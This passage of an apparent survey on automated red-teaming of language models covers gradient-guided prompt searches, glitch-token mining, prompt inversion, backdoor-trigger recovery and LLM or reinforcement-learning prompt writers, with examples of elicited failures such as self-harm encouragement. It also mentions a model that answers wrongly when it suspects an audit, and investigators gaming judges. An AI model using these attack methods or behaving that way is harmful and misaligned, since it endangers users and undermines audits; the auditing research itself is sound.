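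Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, adapted the idea to auditing. With their method, ARCA, the auditor writes a score φ(x, o) for a prompt x and an output o, which might be high when the prompt is harmless and the output is toxic. The search looks for a high-scoring pair in which o is what the model actually writes at temperature 0. Nobody can differentiate that last condition, so ARCA replaces it with the log-probability of the output and maximises:

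φ(x, o) + λ log p(o|x)

The setting λ controls how much the probability counts. If p(o|x) is above one half, so is the probability of each token of o, which means o must be the greedy output. ARCA goes through the positions one at a time and changes tokens in both the prompt and the output. An auditor can therefore search for any toxic output from a harmless prompt without choosing the words in advance.

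ARCA also improves the estimate in two ways. First, it puts several random tokens in the position and averages their gradients. AutoPrompt computes the gradient only at the current token, and the linear estimate gets worse with distance from that token. Second, ARCA accounts for how likely the model is to write each output token, which it takes directly from the model's next-token probabilities. The gradient at an output token captures only how that token affects the words after it, so the gradient of the log-probability is zero for the last token of the output. ARCA then computes the exact score for the top candidates.

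In one experiment, the researchers looked for prompts that would make GPT-2 produce particular toxic comments. Some comments may be impossible to produce at temperature 0, so the researchers also calculated the success rate among comments that at least one run of any method had produced. For three-token comments, ARCA succeeded 58 per cent of the time and AutoPrompt 29 per cent. GBDA, which adjusts probabilities over tokens instead of swapping tokens, succeeded 4 per cent of the time. When searching for any harmless prompt with a toxic output, ARCA reliably found examples and AutoPrompt found none.

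ARCA also exploited errors in the neural toxicity classifier used in its score, returning text that the classifier wrongly rated as toxic. Jones and colleagues therefore switched to a cruder score that adds up the toxicity of individual tokens. This score avoids that problem but misses toxic statements made up of inoffensive words.

### Adding a fluency penalty

Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which tests a random selection of promising replacements across the whole prompt at each step and keeps the best. It tends to produce gibberish because nothing in its score favours readable text. Thompson and colleagues extended it into Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), which maximises:

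L = f(t) − λH(t)

Here f(t) is the score of prompt t, and H(t) is its cross-entropy, the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. Predictable text has a low cross-entropy. Twelve-token extracts from a large collection of ordinary text had an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the researchers treated anything below 6 as reasonably natural.

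The best value of λ differs between targets, so EPO keeps eight prompts and gives each its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round it makes 32 variants of each prompt, runs the model on all 256 and picks the best variant for each λ. A run of 300 rounds, or about 77,000 tests, took around 200 seconds on one graphics processor. The auditor ends up with prompts ranging from readable ones that have a weak effect on the target to garbled ones that have a strong effect.

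One goal was to find a prompt that made "dog" the most likely next token without containing the word. The prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your" had a cross-entropy of 4.5 and made "dog" about three times as likely as any other token. A garbled prompt with a cross-entropy of 9.8 made it about 100 times as likely.

Thompson and colleagues also compared EPO with undirected sampling. They chose random directions in the model's activations and searched for prompts that pushed the activations furthest along each one, using EPO, 1,024 random prompts or a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text. EPO went furthest when any prompt was allowed, but the scan did slightly better when they kept only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6. So in this experiment, the gradient mainly helped to find prompts unlike ordinary text. A single scan can also cover thousands of targets,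 while EPO must be rerun for each one, so an auditor who has many targets and is interested in ordinary inputs has good reason to scan first.

### Eliciting a behaviour while staying readable

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on 715 tasks. In 205 of them, the aim is to write text that strongly activates a particular feature inside a model. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into directions, each of which ideally stands for one concept. In another 500, the aim is to write a new sentence for the middle of a short story that changes the model's prediction of the next word. The last ten use models with planted backdoors. The benchmark compares methods only on outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because very low values often come from repeating a word.

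On the feature tasks, EPO produced a stronger activation than GPT-4o for 97.3 per cent of features, even though GPT-4o had a description of each feature and examples of text that activated it. The descriptions were sometimes wrong, and one misled GPT-4o about a feature that EPO's use of gradients revealed to respond mostly to the number "1". EPO beat GCG on 92.4 per cent of features, largely because most of GCG's outputs were too garbled to count.

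Two additions improved EPO further. In one, GPT-4o rewrites the current prompts every 50 rounds. This version beat plain EPO on 57 per cent of features and lost on 38 per cent. In the other, a second language model keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and fills in new text around them. This version won on 60 per cent and lost on 37 per cent.

The upper limit of 9 is loose enough to admit one of the "dog" prompts from the earlier study, which mixes words with stray code symbols and scores 8.8. This may help explain why EPO beat the best examples from ordinary text on 95.1 per cent of features here, when a scan of ordinary text had matched it under the stricter limit of 6. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, compared methods by activation alone and found that GCG beat EPO on 63.2 per cent of features, though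 their version of GCG also ran six separate prompts, which gave it more chances to find a good one.

GPT-4o did best on the story tasks, where it had the target word and could write a sentence that led to it naturally. EPO often took shortcuts. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the goal was to make the model predict that experts would call the plan "rash". EPO produced a nonsensical sentence that mentioned shingles and a fever, which made the model predict "rash" in the sense of the skin condition. The next word changed as intended, but this shows nothing about how the model evaluates healthcare plans.

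The backdoor tasks were the hardest. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1 per cent of its attempts and never recovered a password of two or three tokens. Graham and colleagues think this is because EPO gets no reward until the whole password is present. On another model, which gives wrong answers when a system log suggests that it is being audited, EPO failed until they had it maximise a better score, the output of a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to detect the trigger. The resulting prompts produced the behaviour nearly every time, but training the classifier required examples of the trigger, which an auditor would not normally have.

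### Searching for a single token

Glitch tokens are entries in a model's vocabulary that it cannot handle properly, and searching for them is a much smaller task. For example, Llama-2-7B-chat answered "hello world" when asked to repeat "Mediabestanden". *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it on three different prompts. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so checking all of them would take at most 456,000 short queries. An auditor could run that many on a small model, which raises the question of whether guidance is worth using at all.

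GlitchMiner uses the model's uncertainty as its partial-credit signal. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The search starts at one token and finds the 32 tokens with the closest embeddings. It picks the eight with the highest entropy according to the first-order estimate, measures the actual entropy for each, and moves to the token with the highest.

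The restriction to close neighbours matters because the estimate is most accurate over short distances. When Wu and colleagues removed the restriction, the search found far fewer glitch tokens. Enlarging the neighbourhood also generally made the results worse.

They compared GlitchMiner with two methods that use simple patterns in the embeddings. Magikarp starts with the tokens whose embeddings are unusually small, and GlitchHunter looks for clusters. These are the average numbers of glitch tokens found in ten models:

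| Method | First 1,000 tokens tested | First 2,000 tokens tested |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchHunter | 41 | 83 |
| Magikarp | 554 | 886 |
| GlitchMiner | 612 | 980 |

GlitchMiner's lead over Magikarp is modest and uneven. Two Llama models account for about 60 per cent of the difference at 2,000 tokens. Magikarp was ahead on Llama-3.1-8B after 1,000 tokens, with 664 glitches to GlitchMiner's 568, and on Qwen2.5 after 2,000. A rule of thumb that takes little compute can do nearly as well at finding failures as following the gradient.

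These counts also don't show how many glitch tokens each method would miss. On Qwen2.5, the first 1,000 tokens that each method tested were all glitches, so the test budget ran out while there were still more to find. An auditor who needs to find every glitch token should check the whole vocabulary, and can use GlitchMiner or Magikarp to decide the order.

### Testing a search on known answers

There are too many prompts of several tokens to check them all, so when a search finds nothing, either no prompt produces the behaviour or the search is too weak to find one. Carlini and colleagues faced this question in 2023, after ARCA and GBDA had mostly failed to make Vicuna produce toxic text.

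They built a test in which a solution was certain to exist. They took pieces of text from Wikipedia, placed up to a million different token sequences in front of each one, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama", but if the text before it is "The first name [", it will probably write a closing bracket. They chose outputs that only about one sequence in a million produced, then asked each method to find any sequence that worked. The solutions were 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens long. In a second round, the methods could use up to ten times as many tokens as the known solution:

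| Method | Same length as the known solution | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100 per cent because the test includes only outputs that it had already found. A fresh random search of a million sequences would succeed about 63 per cent of the time, still far better than ARCA. The test does not cover outputs too rare for brute force to find, where a gradient might be the only practical guide. But it did settle the question about Vicuna, because methods that miss nine in ten known solutions cannot show that a model has no harmful prompts. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would succeed on such models, and GCG did so the following month.

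In a more recent test with known answers, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (*GPT, But Backwards*, 2025) fed random prompts of one to ten tokens to a 33-million-parameter story-writing model and recorded all the next-token logits. They then used each method to try to recover the exact prompt from those logits. Their own method, SODA, recovered 79.5 per cent of the prompts, compared with 11.8 per cent for GCG and 10.1 per cent for ARCA with similar computing time.

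SODA treats each position in the prompt as a weighted blend of every token in the vocabulary and uses gradients to adjust the weights. At each step, it checks whether the highest-weighted tokens, used as a real prompt, give the right logits. It continually shrinks the weights towards zero and restarts parts of the calculation at regular intervals to escape dead ends. Without the shrinking, its success rate fell to 20.0 per cent, so much of the improvement over older methods came from details of the optimiser.

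The results get worse quickly as prompts get longer. SODA recovered every three-token prompt but only 13.6 per cent of ten-token ones. On Qwen-2.5-3B it recovered 42.4 per cent of five-token prompts and none with nine tokens or more.

Full logits also give the search an unusually large amount of information, with about 50,000 numbers to match. When SODA had only 25 tokens of output text to work from, it recovered 3.6 per cent of prompts, and GCG recovered 1.7 per cent. An auditor's position is closer to this text-only test, but the low figures exaggerate the difficulty because they count only the original prompt as a success, while an auditor would accept any prompt that produced the same text.

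A known success rate makes a failed search easier to interpret. SODA finds about 90 per cent of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps when it has the logits. If it finds no such prompt for a given output, the odds that one exists fall about tenfold. Skapars and colleagues describe this as 90 per cent confidence that there is none, but the probability also depends on how likely such a prompt was before the search. The calculation covers only one prompt length at a time, which the auditor has to choose in advance.

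### Noisy estimates and dead ends

Much of the difficulty comes from the first-order estimate. Cardoso and colleagues tested how well it ranks replacements by taking prompts from earlier GCG runs and trying 64 of the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates. The replacements that raised the score were spread almost evenly across the ranking, although the top-ranked ones accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. They also tried replacements to which the language model assigned high probability in that position. Many of these raised the score despite having poor estimates, and the tokens with the worst estimates were mostly punctuation and formatting. Ranking by gradient therefore turns up a few very good replacements among many ordinary ones and misses other good ones.

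A search can also reach a local optimum, a prompt that no single replacement improves even though much better prompts exist. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word that spans two tokens. Changing either token alone breaks the word and makes the text less fluent, often with no gain in score, so the search never changes both. Testing every pair of replacements is impractical, because a 12-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 allows 600,000 single replacements but about 165 billion double ones.

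Where a search gets stuck depends on where it starts and on chance. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example", and the highest activation in each run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. An auditor who ran it only once might have concluded that the neuron could barely be activated. Cardoso and colleagues found that even runs from the same starting prompt often ended far apart. Starting from text the model had written, instead of random tokens, gave a better result 62 per cent of the time.

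The simplest remedy is to run the search several times independently. Another is to begin without gradients. Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, first builds prompts by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability, keeping the best few prompts at each step. It then improves them by replacing tokens, guided by both gradients and the model's predictions. ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4 per cent of features and the gradient-free search alone on 84.0 per cent. GCG had done better on features in the model's early layers and the gradient-free search on those in the last layers, so combining them partly made up for the weaknesses of each.

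### Hits that no user would type

Even a successful search may return a string that looks meaningless. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2025) examined such prompts for six language models and found some structure in them. The last token is often intelligible and strongly affects the output. Some earlier tokens have no effect and can be removed; they are probably there because the search had to fill a fixed number of positions. Others are filler that unrelated tokens can replace, and the rest are keywords loosely related in meaning to the output.

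A fluency penalty makes the strings more readable but the search harder. When Cardoso and colleagues added one to GCG, stronger penalties gave lower activations, and human raters, who judged prompts from only one setting, found them no easier to interpret. ADAPT applies its penalty mainly in the later rounds, after the search has found a string worth making more fluent.

Such strings are very unlikely to appear in real use. A 12-token prompt with a cross-entropy of 8 is about 10²² times less likely than one at the ordinary average of 3.7. Finding it still matters if an attacker might run the same search, and the weakness may extend to other models. The ARCA researchers took 100 nonsense prompts that made GPT-2 write toxic comments and tried them on the much larger GPT-3, where a fifth of them also produced toxic text.

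An auditor who cares about ordinary users can treat the string as a clue. The keywords and the last token suggest what the model is reacting to, so the auditor can write natural prompts on the same subject and measure how often they produce the behaviour. If none do, the failure may depend on the odd string itself.

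## Search by language models and reinforcement learning

Gradient-guided searches need the model's weights and often return strings that no user would type. A second language model can write prompts in ordinary language, using only the target's responses. The auditor describes a behaviour and asks the second model for prompts that might produce it in the target. A judge scores the responses, and the second model uses the results to write new prompts. If the target gives a reckless answer about one medicine, for example, the second model can ask about others, or ask the same question in the voice of a worried parent.

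When a language model writes the test prompts, an auditor can feed the results back to it in two ways. The auditor can add them to the model's context, which lets it revise its approach during a search, but the model retains nothing once the search ends. The auditor can also train the model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts its weights to make successful prompts more likely. This takes more queries, but the auditor can reuse the trained model.

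Tests that adapt to the target can reveal patterns of failure as well as single failures. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) found hundreds of tasks on which leading models of the time failed systematically. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini was prone to hallucinate when its context repeated a fabrication.

### The first large comparison

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for questions that would make a chatbot reply offensively. Both the chatbot and the question generator used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. A smaller model, trained as a classifier, estimated the probability r that each reply was offensive.

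"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" started with undirected sampling. Gopher continued the opening "List of questions to ask someone: 1." until it had generated 500,000 different questions. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them, or 3.7 per cent.

The other three methods built on these results. In the few-shot version, the researchers added five of the earlier questions to the list that Gopher continued. They chose each with a probability proportional to exp(r/0.1), so a question with an r of 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with an r of 0.1. This produced more offensive replies, and the new questions were about as varied as the earlier ones. Fine-tuning Gopher on the successful questions produced offensive replies about as often as the few-shot version, but the questions were less varied.

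Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model and used −log(1 − r) as the reward, which is 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. A penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its starting point. With the weakest penalty, more than 40 per cent of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78 per cent of the questions contained the word "invisible". Most were versions of asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. In a sample of 1,000 questions, reinforcement learning would produce over 400 that drew offensive replies, largely on one subject, compared with about 37 on assorted subjects from undirected sampling.

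A stronger penalty reduced this problem. At the strongest setting tested, the questions were about as varied and as likely to succeed as those that paid human testers had written for an earlier dataset. The human testers relied more on provocation, and 36 per cent of their questions were offensive, compared with at most 19 per cent for reinforcement learning and 2.3 per cent for undirected sampling. The successful questions from undirected sampling are therefore the most relevant to a polite user.

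### The reward, and why zero teaches nothing

A reward for hits alone would favour any prompt that works, however strange or repetitive. Li and colleagues add a term for natural wording and a term for variety. For a prompt x, the reward has this form:

R(x) = s(x) + β₂ log p(x) − β₁ log π(x)

Here s(x) is the score for eliciting the behaviour, p(x) is the probability of the prompt under an ordinary language model, and π(x) is its probability under the prompt writer. The second term penalises unnatural prompts. In one experiment β₂ was 0.1, so a prompt a million times less likely than another scored 1.4 points lower on this term. The third term penalises prompts that the writer already produces often, which encourages it to try others. When β₁ and β₂ are equal, the two terms together penalise the KL divergence between the prompt writer and the ordinary model. Perez and colleagues used a penalty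 of this kind, with their fine-tuned Gopher as the reference.

In a common version of training, each prompt in a group gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the others. The update makes prompts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If the score s(x) is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and every prompt in the group misses, the score contributes zero to every advantage. The advantages then depend only on the other two terms, so the prompt writer learns to write natural and varied prompts but learns nothing about the behaviour.

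This is normal for a rare behaviour. If one prompt in 100,000 produces a hit, only about one in 390 batches of 256 prompts will contain one. When a batch does contain a hit, the update reinforces everything about that prompt, including details that had nothing to do with its success.

Perez and colleagues avoided the problem because the behaviour they were looking for was common and their classifier gave partial credit. They also started reinforcement learning from a model already trained on thousands of hits. An auditor looking for a much rarer behaviour needs another signal.

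### Investigator agents

Li and colleagues measure how likely the target is to write one particular response, instead of checking whether a hit occurred. This probability is almost never zero, so its logarithm can show progress that sampling would never reveal, such as when a prompt raises the probability from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰. The auditor needs access to the target's probabilities but not to its gradients.

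Their prompt writer, which they call an investigator, receives a desired response y and tries to write a prompt that produces it. Training has three stages:

1. The researchers collect ordinary prompts and record the target's responses. They then reverse the pairs and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. One experiment used a million pairs.
2. The investigator writes several prompts for each desired response. The researchers compare them by log p(y|x), the log-probability of the response, and train the investigator to prefer the better prompt in each pair. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO).
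3. They repeat the second stage with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written, then combine all the versions. This adapts an older optimisation method called Frank–Wolfe.

The first stage uses the fact that it is easier to run a model forwards than to work out which prompt led to a response. It trains the investigator to write prompts on the right subject, but those prompts do not reliably produce the target response. The second stage makes them succeed more often.

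Most audits start from a description of a behaviour instead of an exact response. For these, one model writes a response that fits the description, and a second finds a prompt for that response. When Li and colleagues skipped the intermediate response and trained directly on the judge's score, DPO did no better than the first stage alone, with an average score of −1.13 for both. The two-step version scored −0.70. The judge's score in this test was a graded probability, so a total absence of signal can't fully explain the result, but a specific response was evidently a much easier target than a high score from the judge.

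They used this approach to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct support false claims from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. The full method succeeded on 85.2 per cent of the claims, with 25 prompts for each. The investigator from the first stage succeeded on 81.7 per cent, so the later stages added little here. For descriptions of symptoms from a psychiatric manual, the later stages raised the success rate from 75.5 to 80.7 per cent.

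Some of the hits are debatable. For the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and Llama continued the story. This continuation is fiction and should not count as a false belief. The judge in these experiments was the same Llama model as the target, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their investigators sometimes exploited language-model judges.

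### The propensity bound

Aiming for one response is limiting because a model can usually show a behaviour in many ways. Transluce, the non-profit laboratory behind WeirdChat, developed a reward that covers many responses. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the reward was too sparse when behaviours were very rare, so Transluce began sampling responses from a separate proposal model. These samples give a smoother reward called the propensity bound. Transluce describes it on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page as a lower bound on how often, and how much, a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language.

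Importance sampling shows how a bound like this can work. Suppose the proposal q writes only responses that show the behaviour. The average of p(y|x)/q(y|x) over its responses cannot exceed P(hit|x), the target's true probability of showing the behaviour on prompt x. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so:

log P(hit|x) ≥ average of log[p(y|x)/q(y|x)] over responses y drawn from q

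If the judge gives each response a score between 0 and 1, adding the logarithm of that score to each term gives a lower bound on the target's average score.

For example, suppose the proposal writes two harmful responses, each half of the time, and these are the only two possible. On prompt A, the target would write them with probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. On prompt B, the probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶:

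| Prompt | True probability of a hit | Lower bound | Reward (log of the bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00000101 | 0.0000002 | −15.4 |
| B | 0.000101 | 0.00002 | −10.8 |

If the auditor sampled 100 responses to each prompt, they would almost certainly find no hits, and both prompts would look equally safe. The bound shows that B is the better place to continue. It is about five times too low for both prompts, but this does not affect the ranking.

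A poor proposal makes the bound much looser, because the gap between the two sides is the reverse KL. For Xun and colleagues' prompted sampler, the reverse KL was about 25, which would put the bound too low by a factor of about 70 billion. Such a bound could still rank prompts if it were equally loose for all of them. Otherwise, training might favour prompts that make the target's hits resemble the proposal's over prompts that produce more hits.

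In one result Schwettmann gives from training with the bound, the investigator wrote a message as an anxious and depressed user asking for guidance, and a Qwen model responded by encouraging self-harm. The message is readable, and a real person could have sent something like it. Transluce is also building simulators of realistic users to learn how often such situations arise.

### Searching for kinds of prompt

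Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, object that a prompt found by this kind of search may work only because of its exact wording, which no user will reproduce. The failures in *Chunky Post-Training* mostly still occurred after rephrasing, but searching for individual prompts does nothing to avoid those that depend on exact wording. Rahn and colleagues therefore search for categories, which are short lists of attributes such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." If many different queries in a category cause a failure, a real user's query in that category probably will too.

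They began with 1.4 million public user queries, about half of them from WildChat, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe each in ten attributes. They used this data to train two small models. A category generator writes categories in roughly the proportions found in the data, and a query generator writes realistic queries for any category. The search can change only the category, and the query generator stays fixed, which keeps individual queries close to ordinary ones.

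To score responses, they trained a reward model for each of 12 principles, which they took from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The training data were pairs of responses in which another model had marked the worse one. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first is worse is:

1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

A lead of 2.2 points corresponds to a probability of 90 per cent. A category's score is the average over 16 queries.

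The first of their two algorithms, Category-Level RL (CRL), trains the category generator by reinforcement learning. It draws categories in pairs, scores both and makes the higher-scoring one more likely. During training, CRL uses the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average, because this produced categories with higher average scores.

The second method, Query-Category Iteration (QCI), changes no weights. It keeps a pool of the five highest-scoring queries and asks Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a category made up of five attributes they share. It then tests 240 new queries. Forty come from random categories, and the other 200 come from subsets of the five attributes, with 40 for each subset size from one to five. The best queries enter the pool, and Claude writes a new category. If the high scores depend on the query being in Chinese, for example, queries without that attribute will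 tend to drop out of the pool. The searches converged quickly, and their results depended heavily on the first random queries, so each run consists of 15 independent searches.

Rahn and colleagues compared both algorithms with drawing categories at random, allowing each method 102,400 queries to the target. That is enough to score 6,400 random categories. These are the average scores of the best category found on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over three runs:

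| Principle the model should not break | Random sampling | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of the user | 0.38 | 9.80 | 6.55 |
| AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.16 | 10.4 | 9.14 |
| Illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Claiming a personal history | 2.32 | 9.99 | 9.55 |
| Claiming a physical form | 3.15 | 8.73 | 7.60 |
| Racism | −2.25 | 7.12 | 6.00 |
| Religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
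| Self-preservation | −1.10 | 7.73 | 6.22 |
| Sexism | −0.92 | 8.85 | 6.91 |
| Torture or cruelty | −1.44 | 5.75 | 3.50 |
| Unethical behaviour | −1.31 | 2.10 | 0.89 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. The smallest lead over random sampling is 2.2 points, for QCI on unethical behaviour, and most are far larger. Both algorithms also beat random sampling on all four principles tested with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4.1-Mini. Rahn and colleagues describe random sampling as similar to simulating a deployment, so the comparison suggests that a directed search can find concentrated failures with far fewer queries. QCI improved faster when the budget was small, but CRL usually scored slightly higher by the end.

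However, the comparison let the algorithms use prompts that openly ask for bad behaviour, and they did. When searching for abuse by GPT-4.1-Mini, one CRL run arrived at a category with more than ten attributes, including explicit instructions to be hostile and swear in Spanish, and the model insulted the user. The scores therefore show that the algorithms are good at raising the reward, but not how much better they are at finding failures on innocent queries. The budget also counts only queries to the target, not the calls to Claude or the training of the generators and reward models.

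To find innocent queries, Rahn and colleagues added a filter that gives the minimum reward to any query that asks for the behaviour too directly. With this filter, they found surprising failures across seven models (the four above and three versions of Claude). When asked in Chinese for a timeline of future technology, Llama predicted that AI would rule humanity. GPT-4.1-Mini included contraband weapons in lists of useful items for surviving prison. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested insurance fraud and other serious crimes when asked for business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal. Claude 3.5 Haiku cited "aggressive migrants" when asked in Russian about the drawbacks of Paris.

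Whether other examples count as violations depends on how strictly one reads the principle. When asked for a casual essay on the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote fondly about a childhood in China. This breaks the rule against claiming a life history, but a user who wants a casual essay may well expect a fictional narrator. Llama wrote bigoted advertisements when asked to reproduce the attitudes of the 1950s, which is what a historian might have wanted.

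The attributes also provide clues about the causes of a failure. In the Paris example, changing any one of the four attributes made the failure less common. Rahn and colleagues suspect that models learn accidental associations between topics, languages and formats when developers train them on separate datasets.

A category with a high score may still matter little in practice, because adding attributes to a category raises its failure rate but reduces the number of queries that fit it. Suppose a narrow category covers one query in 100,000 and fails half the time, while a broad one covers one in 1,000 and fails 2 per cent of the time. The broad category then contains four times as many failures. Neither algorithm accounts for a category's share of traffic, so an auditor has to estimate it separately.

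### WeirdChat's two searches

Chowdhury and colleagues built the WeirdChat catalogue by running such searches on a large scale across six models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. They looked only for behaviours that a single user message can trigger. They used a white-box method, which evolves prompts towards a chosen behaviour, and a black-box method, which generates many prompts and tests them all.

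They then grouped similar successful prompts into patterns, sampled many new responses to estimate how often each pattern produces the behaviour, and had a language model rank the results by how surprising or dangerous they were. The catalogue contains over 175,000 transcripts in more than 1,300 patterns. Its totals combine both methods, so they don't show which is more efficient. Evolution is useful for a specific behaviour that random prompts rarely produce, provided the white-box score improves before any prompt produces the behaviour. Bulk testing doesn't need this score, and one batch of responses can be checked for many behaviours.

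In one transcript, a user asks Nemotron for a meaningful ritual to seal a friendship, something "visceral and physical", and the model describes one involving serious self-harm. In another, a user asking how to clean grout mentions being on hands and knees and getting dirty, and Inkling makes a sexual advance. Neither user asks for anything harmful, but their wording is not neutral. Real people could write these messages, though most questions about grout contain no such cues.

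The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six targets. Human reviewers helped correct its rubrics, but it could still be more lenient towards responses like its own. The number of patterns is therefore a weak basis for comparing Gemma with the other models.

### Collapse onto a few prompts

The repeated questions about invisibility in Perez and colleagues' experiment are an example of diversity collapse. Once a prompt writer finds something that works, repeating it brings more reward than trying something new. An auditor learns almost nothing from the hundredth version of the same question, and the search may miss other failures.

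Li and colleagues measured the effect on text from the web. After DPO, their investigator mostly told the target to repeat the desired text. To get "over the lazy dog", for instance, it could ask the model to repeat those words, or it could write "The quick brown fox jumps" and let the model continue. The first approach only shows that the model can copy. The third training stage penalises strategies that earlier versions have used, with these results:

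| Investigator | Average score | Score of its best prompt | Entropy (variety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| After DPO | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| All versions combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

DPO raised the average score but more than halved the variety. The combined investigator scored worse on average than DPO, but its best prompt for each text was better, probably because different texts suit different strategies. On requests that the target should refuse, the combined version matched DPO's 98 per cent success rate and raised the entropy, a measure of variety, from 0.30 to 2.08.

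Another remedy is to store the best prompts in a grid and require the search to fill every cell. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid of 100 cells, each pairing one of ten kinds of harm with one of ten styles of prompt. The system takes a prompt from one cell and asks a language model to adapt it for another, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. It discards the new prompt if the wording is too close to the original. Otherwise, a judge compares the responses to the new prompt and the current prompt in the cell it was adapted for, and the system keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful response.

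After 2,000 rounds, about 92 of the 100 stored prompts worked on two Llama models, and 98 on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch or adapted prompts only within their own cells. Prompts that work for one kind of harm are therefore useful starting points for others, and variety helps the search as well as the final collection. But the grid guarantees variety only along the two dimensions the researchers chose, so it has no separate cell for, say, a failure that depends on the user's language.

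A search can also receive extra reward for prompts unlike those it has already tried, as in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024). Novel prompts can lead to new errors by the classifier that judges responses, as well as new failures by the target. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 2 is asked how to tell whether a cat is a good friend, and politely explains that cats cannot be friends with humans. The classifier gave this a 98.7 per cent probability of being toxic. The paper also reports that no human participant elicited a response scoring above 50 per cent, and treats this as evidence for automation. If the automated system's successes include cases like the cat example, some of its advantage comes from classifier errors.

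Restarting the search is a simpler precaution, and QCI runs 15 searches for this reason. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigating agent that fixated on its early hypotheses. Running many copies and combining their findings raised the agent's success rate on one test from 13 to 42 per cent. A penalty for straying from ordinary text is less dependable. It worked for Perez and colleagues, but Rahn and colleagues dropped it from CRL because it made training unstable.

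Perez and colleagues measured variety by comparing the word sequences in their questions, so two questions that expose the same failure in different words would count as varied. Grouping hits by what went wrong, as WeirdChat does, gives a better idea of how many separate problems a search has found.

### When to generate prompts in bulk

An adaptive search has to save enough queries to repay the cost of setting it up. Suppose bulk generation has a hit rate of p₀, and an adaptive search reaches a rate of p₁ after T queries of training. To collect K hits, the adaptive search needs fewer queries if:

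T + K/p₁ < K/p₀

Perez and colleagues' hit rates were 3.7 per cent without training and 40 per cent with it, so adaptive search needs about 25 fewer queries per hit. If training took 100,000 queries, adaptive search would need fewer queries in total only after about 4,100 hits. An auditor who wanted 100 examples could get them from around 2,700 prompts without training, and the examples would be more varied.

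If the bulk hit rate were one in 100,000, the same training would save more effort than it takes after about the first hit. But training is also least likely to work when hits are this rare, because an ordinary reward is nearly always zero. Adaptive search is therefore most useful when hits are rare and another signal, such as the propensity bound or a graded judge, can guide it. Without such a signal, the auditor can generate prompts in bulk until a few hits appear and then adapt from those, as Perez and colleagues did.

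Bulk generation is also better for comparing models. If a search adapts to each model, a difference in hit rates may only mean that the search worked better on one model than on another. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, using scenarios generated by their Bloom tool. The rates still depend on what the scenario writer treats as relevant.

That dependence affects every method in which a language model writes the prompts. Perez and colleagues note that a biased prompt writer will neglect some subjects and groups of people, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to compensate. Generating more questions helps cover subjects that the model raises occasionally, but it does not help find an arbitrary trigger phrase like Khilar's.

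## Searching inside the model instead of over prompts

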